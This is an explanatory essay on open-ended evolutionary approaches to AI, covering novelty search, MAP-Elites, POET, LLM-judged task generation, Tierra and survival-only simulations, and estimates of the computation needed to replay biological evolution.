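Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve neural networks for maze robots, with two mazes and 40 runs of each method. The methods differed only in how they scored the robots. One method, the control, gave every robot a random score.

| Basis for selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 (solved runs) |
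| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | not given |
| Random | 21 | not given | 4 | not given |

In the hard maze, selecting robots for getting close to the exit was no better than selecting them at random. (Lehman and Stanley give the number of solved runs as three in one place and four in another, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

They designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results show how badly a reasonable score can fail but don't measure how often that happens. A second experiment used a standard problem in the field, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for selection by distance. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from selection by distance covered 6.8 metres.

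Novelty search also depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, a robot could score as novel by moving through the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selection by closeness to the exit did no better, solving it in 2.

The performance of novelty search also depended on the behaviour description. Recording each robot's position 200 times during its run, instead of once at the end, made little difference. Recording only which of 16 squares the robot stopped in made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Novelty search did much worse when the description was the robot's distance from the exit, solving 11 of 40 runs, because this measure can't distinguish a robot in a dead end from one equally far from the exit on the correct route.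 The fitness function used the same measure, and searching for new values of it still worked better than searching for high fitness.

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, partly because it doesn't specifically reward improving a solution once it finds one. They suggest using an ordinary objective for the final tuning.

### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

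*Quality diversity* methods look for many different kinds of candidate and try to find the best of each. In a population of bears and butterflies, an ordinary evolutionary search for speed would soon eliminate the butterflies, while a quality diversity search would keep the fastest of both.

The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The program divides each feature's range into bands to form a grid, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far within its bands of height and weight. The program repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the robot in it and tests the offspring. The offspring goes into the cell that matches its own height and weight if that cell is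 empty or holds a slower robot.

A tall robot may produce a short offspring that is faster than any short robot so far. The offspring then takes over the cell for short robots, where the search may have been stuck. This is called *goal switching*. The microwave oven arose in a similar way, from work on radar, and rewarding engineers for ever faster cookers would probably not have produced it.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", with 20 runs of each method. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than ordinary evolution, which selected for performance alone. Surprisingly, its best network also performed better, probably because the problem is deceptive. The lineages of four networks they traced had often passed through distant parts of the grid. They called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments,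 so the exact results deserve some caution.

The method has since produced the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, and AlphaEvolve's database of programs uses ideas from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive for a similar reason.

The main drawback is the number of evaluations required, because every cell needs its own good candidate. Two features with ten bands each make 100 cells, and six such features make a million. The best candidates in different cells tend to have similar genotypes, and *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) proposes using this similarity to reduce the number of evaluations.

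MAP-Elites can also let a designer choose a trait to explore without deciding how much to reward it. In an earlier project that evolved soft robots from several materials, the researchers wanted to see designs that used a stiff material similar to bone, but evolution rarely produced them. They could have added a reward for bone to the fitness function, but they didn't know how large to make it, and too large a reward would have produced robots full of useless bone. If the amount of bone is a feature of the grid, MAP-Elites can search for the best robot at each amount.

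### POET

MAP-Elites normally searches within one fixed environment. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that cross them. The system begins with one flat course and one untrained network, then repeats three operations.

1. **New courses.** POET copies courses whose walkers already do well and randomly alters the numbers that describe the terrain, such as the width of gaps and the height of stumps. It keeps a new course only if the walker it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial. It gives priority to the most novel courses and drops the oldest when there are more than 20.
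2. **Training.** An evolution strategy improves each walker on its own course.
3. **Transfer.** POET tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

One example shows why transfer is useful. The walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which was good enough there. POET then made a version of the course with small stumps and placed a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept tripping, and over several hundred rounds it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved the copy back to the flat course, it beat the original walker and kept improving, reaching a score of 349. The original reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

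Wang and colleagues tried to train new walkers directly on five of the difficult courses that POET had solved. A walker needed 230 points to pass. In 25 attempts, none scored more than 40. A fall subtracted 100 points, so the walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which is another case of deception.

The researchers also tried a more sensible alternative, which began on flat ground and gradually made the course more like the target. With as much computation as POET, this often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels, but not at the other two. POET itself needed transfer, and without it solved no courses at the hardest level.

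These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the targets were courses it had already generated and solved. A fairer comparison would also include courses chosen by someone else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target set in advance. That is a serious limitation for someone who needs a robot to cross one particular ravine.

The courses were also all of one kind, because POET could vary only their stumps, gaps, steps and roughness. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

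### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, makes this approach the basis of a plan for general AI, by which he roughly means AI at least as smart as humans. An AI-generating algorithm would start with something simple and produce general AI by itself. Clune says it needs three "pillars":

- an automatic search for network architectures, the patterns in which a network's units connect;
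- an automatic search for learning algorithms, so that the system learns how to learn;
- automatic generation of environments to learn in, including what counts as success there.

He considers the third pillar the hardest and least studied, and describes POET as a first step towards it.

In the alternative, which Clune calls the manual path, researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and then somehow combine them. He lists dozens of possible components and doubts that anyone could debug a machine made of them all. He also points out that researchers used to write by hand the programs that detected edges and textures in images, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own detectors did better. He expects the same to happen to architectures and learning algorithms, especially as computing power gets cheaper. Biological evolution has also produced general intelligence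 once already, without anyone designing it.

Clune argues that rewarding intelligence directly would be a poor way to evolve it, even with a perfect test. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine trying to evolve intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium would fail, and the scores would be uninformative or deceptive as a guide to selection until the population was already about as clever as a child. An open-ended search could instead keep producing new problems and solutions, and general intelligence might eventually be one of the solutions.

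Clune insists that his plan is not an "evolutionary approach", because the outer search for architectures, learning algorithms and environments could use gradients or some other method instead of mutation and selection. He also admits to a tactical reason, since many machine learning researchers have written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss his idea by association. The distinction is still sound, because the plan depends on the system generating its own problems and keeping a varied collection of solutions, and an evolutionary search for one fixed target does neither.

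He thought this path somewhat more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but said he was very unsure. Developments since 2019 partly support his view. Today's leading systems learn most of their abilities from data, as his historical argument would suggest. But people designed their basic architecture and training methods, and the systems learned a great deal from human writing, not from an endless series of environments invented by an algorithm. Biological evolution shows that an open-ended process can produce intelligence, but not that a version using far less computation would.

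### What the designer still chooses

With these methods, the designer doesn't have to know the route to the goal. Describing robots by where they stop would work wherever the maze's exit was, and even a very rough description was enough. POET's designers didn't have to know that a walker on flat ground would benefit from practice with stumps.

Someone still has to decide which differences count. If Lehman and Stanley had described robots by how many times they turned left, the search might have produced robots that spun on the spot by different amounts. They write that a novelty measure, like a fitness function, "must be fitted to the domain". In MAP-Elites, the user chooses the features and the performance measure. POET has no final goal, but people wrote the score that rewards its walkers for moving forward without falling, and set the score limits of 50 and 300 that determine which courses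 survive.

Evolution can exploit a measure of novelty, much as it can exploit a fitness function. For example, a maze robot can always stop a centimetre away from where any other robot has stopped. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that their search could keep producing such robots forever and that nobody would find them interesting.

Clune calls the question of what to reward in an environment generator "wide open". He thinks the most promising idea is to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn from it. But this reward is also a score, and a generator could satisfy both conditions by repeatedly making courses with gaps a few centimetres wider than the last.

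Recent work on simulated worlds still relies on human choices of this kind. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) searched for varied behaviour in a simulation where patterns of matter flow, mix and mutate. They chose the measures of variety, including how far a pattern can be compressed and how much evolutionary change it undergoes. Their method covered significantly more of the range of these measures than random search did. Because the method was designed to cover that range, this result is better evidence that the search works than that its discoveries matter. To judge whether the discoveries matter, they rely on scientists who inspect the results and decide what to run at a larger scale.

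Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, evolved a population of 30 worlds, in each of which several small neural networks compete for territory. Left alone, such worlds often freeze, dissolve into noise or fall to a single winner, so the researchers replaced low-scoring worlds with altered copies of high-scoring ones. Half of the score, essentially Lehman and Stanley's formula, was a world's distance from its eight nearest neighbours in an archive, measured by hand-picked statistics such as how much territory each network held and how often it changed hands. The other half came from a vision model that measured how different the worlds looked from one another. Although nobody had written a score for either behaviour, some of the resulting worlds contained clusters that copied themselves across empty space, and others had large shapes that moved while keeping a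 stable boundary. However, a world could score well only by differing in ways that the statistics or the vision model could detect.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Since 2023, some researchers have used language models to judge which differences matter. People are good at recognising when one task is a trivial variation on another, but bad at writing a formula that detects this. Language models are trained on a great deal of text reflecting what people find interesting or boring, so they may have learned some of that judgement.

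*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simple version of the game Minecraft. A single agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search, but the program had to choose its tasks, just as POET has to choose courses. There were 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, 90 boring ones, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. GPT-3 was given a list of what the agent could already do and predicted which tasks would be interesting next. The program then made the boring ones a thousand times less likely to be chosen.

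| How the program chose tasks | Possible tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By the agent's recent progress | 55 | 9 |
| By progress and GPT-3's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The figures are medians of ten runs. Choosing tasks by progress avoids impossible tasks, but it wastes time on boring ones because the agent can always get a little better at them. With GPT-3's help, the agent spent less time on boring tasks and still learned more of them, presumably because an agent that has learned to make a pickaxe has little trouble collecting four pieces of wood.

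GPT-3 did almost as well as a judge that had the researchers' own classification. That is impressive, but Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and their prompt asked for "interestingly different" skills and included examples of the choices they wanted. The experiment showed that the language model could reliably apply a human judgement, including to two other kinds of boring task. It couldn't show whether the model would recognise a valuable stepping stone that people would have overlooked, which is what an open-ended search most needs.

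*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models for much more of the process. One model is given descriptions of similar tasks that earlier agents learned or failed, and proposes a new task in words. Another turns the proposal into a program that defines the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. A language model then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't new in an interesting way. An agent trains on each accepted task, and the archive records whether the agent succeeded.

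This removes POET's restriction to a few kinds of obstacle. Because the language model writes the reward as well as the world, the same football pitch can be used for a task of hitting a moving target with the ball or one of steering the ball around the target. In principle the system could create any task that a computer can simulate, though Faldor and colleagues limited it to one physics simulator and mostly to a robot with six possible actions.

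Researchers have continued to use large pretrained models in this role. Berdica and colleagues cite two systems from 2025, ASAL and ASAL++, that use such models to guide a search through possible simulated worlds. Their own 2026 system still combines a pretrained model with hand-picked statistics, and the model measures only how different the worlds look, not whether the differences are worthwhile.

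A language model is a more flexible judge than a formula, because it can assess kinds of task that nobody had thought of when the search began. But its standards come from human writing and from the prompt, so the search again depends on the designer's judgement, in a form that is harder to inspect. Anyone can see from a grid of heights and weights which differences the search will ignore, but the best way to find this out with a language model is to look through the tasks it rejected.

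## Selection by survival alone

In survival-only selection, agents in a simulated world reproduce if they gather enough resources and die if they run short. The program never ranks them, so it doesn't even need a formula for what counts as different, which novelty search requires. Any behaviour that leads to more surviving copies tends to spread.

### Tierra and Avida

In most evolutionary software, the program copies the candidates, so someone has to tell it which ones to copy. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that this kind of selection can never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms are not free to "invent their own fitness functions". The organisms in his system, Tierra, copy themselves.

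Ray began with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that did nothing except reproduce. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, and copied itself one instruction at a time into free memory. He put a single copy into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Tierra gave each program short turns on the processor and occasionally flipped a bit at random, mostly during copying. When the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper started deleting programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that made errors moved up the queue.

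Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, and a single flipped bit could produce one. The ancestor marked important places in its code with short patterns. The flipped bit changed the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions, and its offspring had no copying routine and couldn't reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run, but not overwrite, each other's code, so a parasite near a complete program could use that program's copying routine, and it had much less to copy.

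Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, but a parasite of 51 instructions overcame it. Other programs evolved into hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were closely related, and some evolved to reproduce only in groups. Cheaters then invaded these groups. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger, reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

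Ray hadn't specified any of this, but his choices affected what could evolve. He designed Tierra's programming language so that mutants would often still work, because almost any change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. He also decided how to divide processor time. If all programs get equal turns, selection favours short ones because they finish copying themselves sooner. Giving longer programs much longer turns makes selection favour large ones. He ran the programs on a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

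Tierra inspired Avida, which dates from 1993. Standish points out in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Avida's organisms differ only in their rate of reproduction unless experimenters add tasks. Experimenters often add them, as in the EQU experiments, and can change the rewards by editing a file, according to Kenyon College's *Basics of Avida*. The organisms in such experiments still copy themselves, but a person has decided what earns them extra energy, so the results are weak evidence of what survival alone would produce.

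### Trips inland

Bejjani and colleagues ran the most ambitious recent test. Their largest world was a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells with over 60,000 agents alive at once. Each agent had a neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights, which stayed fixed during its life. The first agents had random weights, and offspring inherited a copy with a little random noise added to every weight. A run lasted 2 million steps unless the population died out first.

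The agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action, even resting, uses some water and energy. Energy slowly grows on uneaten biomass, but the total amount of biomass never changes. Each agent's body contains a fixed amount, so a parent has to collect that much extra before it can reproduce, and a dead agent's biomass stays in the cell where it died. At each step the network chooses one action, such as turning, moving forward, eating or reproducing. It has no memory, so it can respond only to what the agent senses at that moment.

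In one experiment, the world consisted of sea and a beach. Agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally one wandered ashore, couldn't find its way back, and died. These deaths gradually moved biomass from the sea to the beach, until the beach was full of food and too little remained in the water to support a population. In a typical 256 × 256 world, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

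Bejjani and colleagues then gave the agents a compass that showed which of four directions they were facing. After about 150,000 steps in a world of the same size, some agents began travelling inland to eat and back to the water to drink. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted to the end of the run. The researchers counted such trips as having evolved in a run if the uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. They ran each condition four times.

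| World size | Compass: trips evolved | Compass: died out | No compass: trips evolved | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

(One of the smallest populations with a compass evolved trips and later died out anyway.)

Four runs are a small sample, but a larger set of 192 runs at two of these sizes supports the pattern. Populations in 128 × 128 worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in 512 × 512 worlds, and a compass multiplied the rate at which trips appeared by about 35.

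Larger worlds helped in some way beyond providing more chances for a lucky mutation. The researchers compared 4 runs at 512 × 512 with 16 at 256 × 256 and 64 at 128 × 128, so that the total area and the total number of starting agents were equal. With a compass, trips evolved in every large world and none of the large populations died out, while many of the small ones did. A bigger population can survive an early disaster that would wipe out a small one. Successful mutants also take longer to spread across a large world, which gives other variants more time to develop.

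The behaviour may be fairly simple. An agent senses how much water it is carrying, so it could manage a trip by heading inland when it has plenty and turning back when it runs low. Results on other terrain fit this idea. On an island or an isthmus, an agent that keeps walking east or west always reaches water, and trips evolved in all four runs on each. No rule that simple works around a lake or a channel, where trips evolved in two and three of the four runs, respectively.

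### Seeing and attacking

A second experiment was set in open sea, where agents could attack any agent in front of them and then eat the biomass left behind. Some agents could see the 7 × 7 cells around them, and the others were blind.

In the 512 × 512 world, populations that could see averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind ones. Sighted agents moved in 26% of steps rather than 42% and ate in 53% rather than 40%, which suggests that they were going straight to food instead of finding it by chance. They attacked less often, in 1.5% of steps rather than 4.5%, but killed about 0.75 agents per attack, twice as many as blind agents did.

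The evidence for better foraging is stronger than that for better hunting. In 128 × 128 worlds, blind agents made slightly more kills per attack than sighted ones. Bejjani and colleagues noticed that blind agents sometimes crowded together, and in a crowd almost any attack hits another agent. Sighted agents may also learn, over generations, to avoid each other, which would make kills per attack a poor measure of hunting skill.

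The paper presents ecology as a possible "mechanism for producing machine intelligence". But John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, does not see the work as a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term. Walsman wants to find out what a world and its agents need for particular behaviours to emerge. For example, he says nobody yet knows whether a virtual octopus would need an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one.

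### Taking the score away

Two 2026 papers describe Genesis, a platform whose agents live on a grid of reacting chemicals and can move, stay idle or secrete a substance. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) explains that the first version scored agents on how quickly they acquired energy, and the second reduced the weight of that score to zero over 2,000 generations. Evolution remained active afterwards in 7 of 12 runs, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted for more than 500 generations. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 83%.

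Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, describes what replaced the score:

- **Physical constraints.** Longer genomes cost more energy, and an agent that can't meet the cost is not viable. Genesis picks survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource gathering and the stability of their interactions, without combining these into one number.
- **A regulator of harshness.** It adjusts the constraints to keep between 70% and 90% of the population viable.
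- **An "immune system".** It cuts back lineages that become too dominant, and brings back old genotypes from an archive when novelty falls too low.

Removing either the regulator or the immune system raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%. Some populations failed because their energy use became too high, others because one lineage took over, and others because they drifted without adapting.

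It is debatable whether this is selection without a fitness function. No single number ranks the agents, but the designer chose the three qualities they compete on, and the immune system uses a measure of novelty similar to the one in novelty search. Evolution stopped without these regulators, which is arguably more informative than the seven successes because it suggests that a world needs more than scarcity and death to keep evolution going.

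Even in the successful runs, the agents' behaviour stopped becoming more complex. Sharma measured complexity by how far a compression program could shrink a record of that behaviour, since a repetitive record shrinks more. In every successful run the measure levelled off between 140 and 155.

The next experiment tested whether agents would get past this limit if they could change their surroundings. In ten runs, the agents secreted a substance that stayed in the environment. In ten control runs, secretion used the same amount of energy but left nothing behind. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown in either group, and the agents' actions were equally complex in both. The substance had built up as intended, but the agents hadn't evolved to use it.

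A later version replaced the genome with a small network that generates the agent's controller, and used NEAT's method of sorting the population into species to protect new designs. Genomes then began to grow. The evidence is still limited, since one set of tests covered four starting seeds and 5,000 generations, and the follow-up used a single seed. In the follow-up, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467, and evolution stagnated when Sharma capped them at 52. However, removing 80% of the connections from a large network didn't hurt its performance, which is hard to reconcile with Sharma's conclusion that the growth was not bloat.

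### Open-ended evolution and its plateaus

Genesis has not achieved open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without settling down. Life on Earth is the standard example. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) call it "effectively open-ended" because after roughly 4 billion years it shows no clear sign of running out of new forms. They also note that researchers disagree on the definition. Some require only endless novelty, while others also require complexity to keep growing.

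Novelty alone is a weak requirement for open-ended evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) discusses a very simple model that generates new entities indefinitely, although the entities are all statistically much the same. The paper therefore requires new entities to be *interesting*, and concedes that the word is vague and subjective. The other kinds of open-endedness it lists include improvements in the capacity to evolve and major transitions, in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one that reproduces as a whole, as single cells did when animals evolved.

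Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed a test that avoids the word. Each type of organism has a counter that rises by one for every time step it survives, on the reasoning that useful innovations last. The total evolutionary activity is then

total activity = number of types × average counter

To measure how much of this comes from adaptation, they compared a simulated world with a "neutral shadow", in which births and deaths happen at the same times but the parents are chosen at random. They classed evolution by whether its adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. The fossil record showed unbounded activity, because the number of families of organisms kept growing. Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, did not show unbounded activity.

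Some artificial systems have since passed the test, which turned out to be less demanding than it seemed. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models until one showed unbounded activity, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that there must be more to open-ended evolution. Alastair Channon's world Geb also passed, but Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of its most complex individuals rises only with the logarithm of the world's size and the maximum size of the individuals' networks. Each doubling of both therefore adds about the same amount of complexity, so making both a thousand times as large adds only about ten times that amount.

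In one run of Tierra, programs got longer without getting more complex. Standish estimated the complexity of 26 types of program from the run by working out roughly how many of their instructions affected what they did. Tierra shared out processor time so that length gave no advantage. Programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, yet the most complex of the 26 was Ray's original ancestor, with a complexity of about 70. One that appeared much later had 397 instructions and a complexity of about 34. The run was not especially long, and the measure depends on what counts as a difference in behaviour.

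Michel and colleagues say that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. One common explanation is that their worlds are too simple, so evolution soon runs out of worthwhile things to discover. *TerraLingua* attributes the plateau to worlds that contain little meaning to build on, and uses language models as the agents to address this. That may well produce richer societies, but it can't show that survival alone leads to intelligence, because the agents start with abilities learned from human writing.

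Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) describe a recent exception in *Hash Chemistry*. Patterns of cells on a grid compete in pairs, and the winner copies itself over the loser. A fixed mathematical function gives each pattern an essentially arbitrary score. Since patterns can be any size, there are always larger ones left to try, and the researchers report that the patterns kept growing. The average score rises at first but then falls as patterns crowd together and interfere with one another, so reproductive success no longer matches the built-in score. This shows that growth needn't stop at a plateau, but the growth is in pattern size, and nothing suggests that larger patterns can do more.

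### The argument from nature

Anyone who still expects a simulated world to produce intelligence can point out that nature did. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Natural selection had no objective.
2. Natural selection produced intelligent animals.
3. So selection can produce intelligence without an objective.
4. A simulation can include whatever made this possible in nature.
5. So a simulation can produce intelligence without an objective.

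The first two premises are true, and the third step follows from them. Step 4 is the weakest, and people often leave it unstated. The plateaus seen so far count against it but don't refute it, because the worlds have been tiny compared with nature, and Bejjani and colleagues found that larger ones worked better. But nobody knows how large or rich a world would have to be, and the cost of running it is a separate problem.

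Even if every step of the argument holds, evolution might produce intelligence only very rarely. Standish notes that our view of evolution is biased, since we could only have arisen on a planet where it led to intelligence. If that happens on one suitable planet in a billion, the inhabitants of that planet would see what we see, and a designer who copied its conditions perfectly might still need a billion runs.

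Even without a score, the designer still influences what evolves. Bejjani and colleagues gave their agents a compass from the start, whereas birds evolved their magnetic sense, and without the compass almost every population on the beach failed. The designers also supplied eating, attacking and reproduction as ready-made actions, and set the amount of biomass needed to produce a child. When they raised the share of cells that began with biomass from 1/16 to 1/2, the average peak population rose from about 1,600 to 5,400 and trips evolved more reliably. At a tenth of the usual mutation size of 0.03, populations developed new behaviour too slowly to survive, and at ten times the usual size they also died out.

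These settings largely determined whether anything interesting evolved at all, and people had to find values that worked. But the settings weren't a hidden objective, because none of them described a trip inland. Even the food on the beach wasn't all placed by the designers, since much of it came from agents that had died there.

### Why survivors needn't be useful

Someone developing an AI system also needs the intelligence to be useful to people, and nothing in the argument shows that it will be. Survival-only selection favours whatever leads to more copies in that particular world. In Tierra this included using other programs' code and taking over their processor time. A virtual octopus might be clever at finding food and hiding from predators but have no tendency to answer questions or follow instructions.

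A designer could make survival depend on usefulness, for instance by giving agents energy whenever they do something that a person wants. But then somebody has to define or judge what counts as useful. The energy reward also works as a fitness function and carries the same risk of exploits, because agents would evolve to get the energy whether or not they had done what the person wanted.

A more promising plan is to let survival produce general abilities first, then train or breed the survivors for particular tasks. People did something similar when they bred dogs from wolves. The designer would not have to specify all the abilities in advance. However, the second stage would still need an objective, and the first might leave the agents with habits that are hard to remove, such as taking resources from anyone who can't stop them.

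### Is a world easier to specify than a goal?

Supporters of survival-only selection can reply that every method requires designers to specify something, and that a world is easier to specify than a goal. Nobody can list the abilities that lead step by step to scientific research, let alone say how much credit each deserves. The rules of a world can be short, and its inhabitants create new challenges for one another. In Tierra, parasites gave resistant programs an advantage, and the spread of resistance then favored parasites that could get around it, without Ray having to think of either challenge.

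A simulated world can provide intermediate steps that no designer has listed. It also avoids the problem of organisms cheating at a task, since a world like Tierra sets no task and a parasite there is simply surviving. But that advantage lasts only as long as the designer has no particular result in mind. Someone who wants an intelligent and useful system has to choose rules that lead to one, which is much harder than writing down just any world, and no existing theory identifies those rules.

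In practice, designers build a world, see what evolves, and adjust it. They are selecting worlds by their results, so they need some idea of what a good result looks like. Feedback is also slower than with an ordinary fitness function, because judging one world takes an entire evolutionary run.

Automating this search reintroduces an explicit score. Berdica and colleagues selected worlds for novelty, and POET selects obstacle courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. Sharma plans to use Genesis to evolve the physical laws of 100 worlds, letting each world reproduce in proportion to the complexity it sustains. This would score the worlds but still not the agents inside them, and someone would have to make sure that the measure of complexity didn't reward worlds full of elaborate but useless behaviour.

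## The computation needed to repeat evolution

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates how much computation it would take to replay the evolution of animal brains. With a very simple model of each brain cell, its figures give about 10^37 arithmetic operations per second for a year. The largest AI data centre in May 2026 could perform about 10^21 operations per second.

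### Two arguments from evolution

Human evolution is a popular reason for thinking that people can build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this reasoning. They call the more specific one the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

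1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not especially hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to match, within a human timescale, all the selection that went into producing it.
4. So before long, people will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running evolution on computers.

The argument from problem difficulty shares the first two premises but doesn't require anyone to imitate evolution. According to this argument, if a blind process found intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem can't be extremely difficult for engineers, so they will probably solve it before too long by some method.

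This second argument doesn't depend on any claim about computing power, but it requires a separate reason to be optimistic about engineers. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone optimistic enough wouldn't need evolution as evidence, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

Both arguments fail if premise 2 is false. Only the first argument depends on premise 3, the one premise that a calculation can test.

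### Counting neurons

In most evolutionary searches, testing the candidates takes nearly all the computation. Testing a candidate's intelligence presumably requires simulating its brain, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons (brain cells) rather than animals.

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24. This is a generous count, since many small insects have only a few thousand.
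2. Other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25. Humans hardly affect it. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with under 10^18 neurons between them.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. Each second of evolution therefore takes 10^25 × 10^3 = 10^28 operations.
4. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did. That takes 10^28 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second.

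A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole replay takes about 3 × 10^44 operations. A computer a hundred times slower could perform the same number of operations in a century.

The result depends heavily on how much detail the neuron model includes.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for a one-year replay | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
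| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Each neuron divided into many parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10^34, a thousand times higher. The error understates the minimum computation needed to repeat evolution, yet they still concluded that doing so was infeasible. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, reaching even 10^31 would take a century.

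### The computers of 2026

Supercomputers have kept roughly to that pace. LineShine, a Chinese machine that ranked first in the TOP500 (2026) list in June, performs 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, about 200 times as many as the leader in 2012.

AI data centres are much faster, partly because they calculate with less precise numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest one in late May 2026 was equivalent to 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 has a theoretical peak of 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the peak for the whole site would be about 1.5 × 10^21. At that speed, the replay with very simple neurons would take nearly seven quadrillion years, or about 500,000 times the age of the universe.

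The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 figures, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Repeating evolution would take 600 quadrillion times as many.

Training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, they would reach 3 × 10^44 operations in about 25 years, but a lack of energy would stop the growth long before then. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. At the same efficiency, 10^37 operations per second would take about 3.5 × 10^24 watts, which is around 1% of the Sun's output. Chips would have to be 20 million times as efficient to run on all the sunlight that reaches Earth. So premise 3 is false for a straightforward replay, and the argument depends on how much of evolution a designer can leave out.

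### What a designer could leave out

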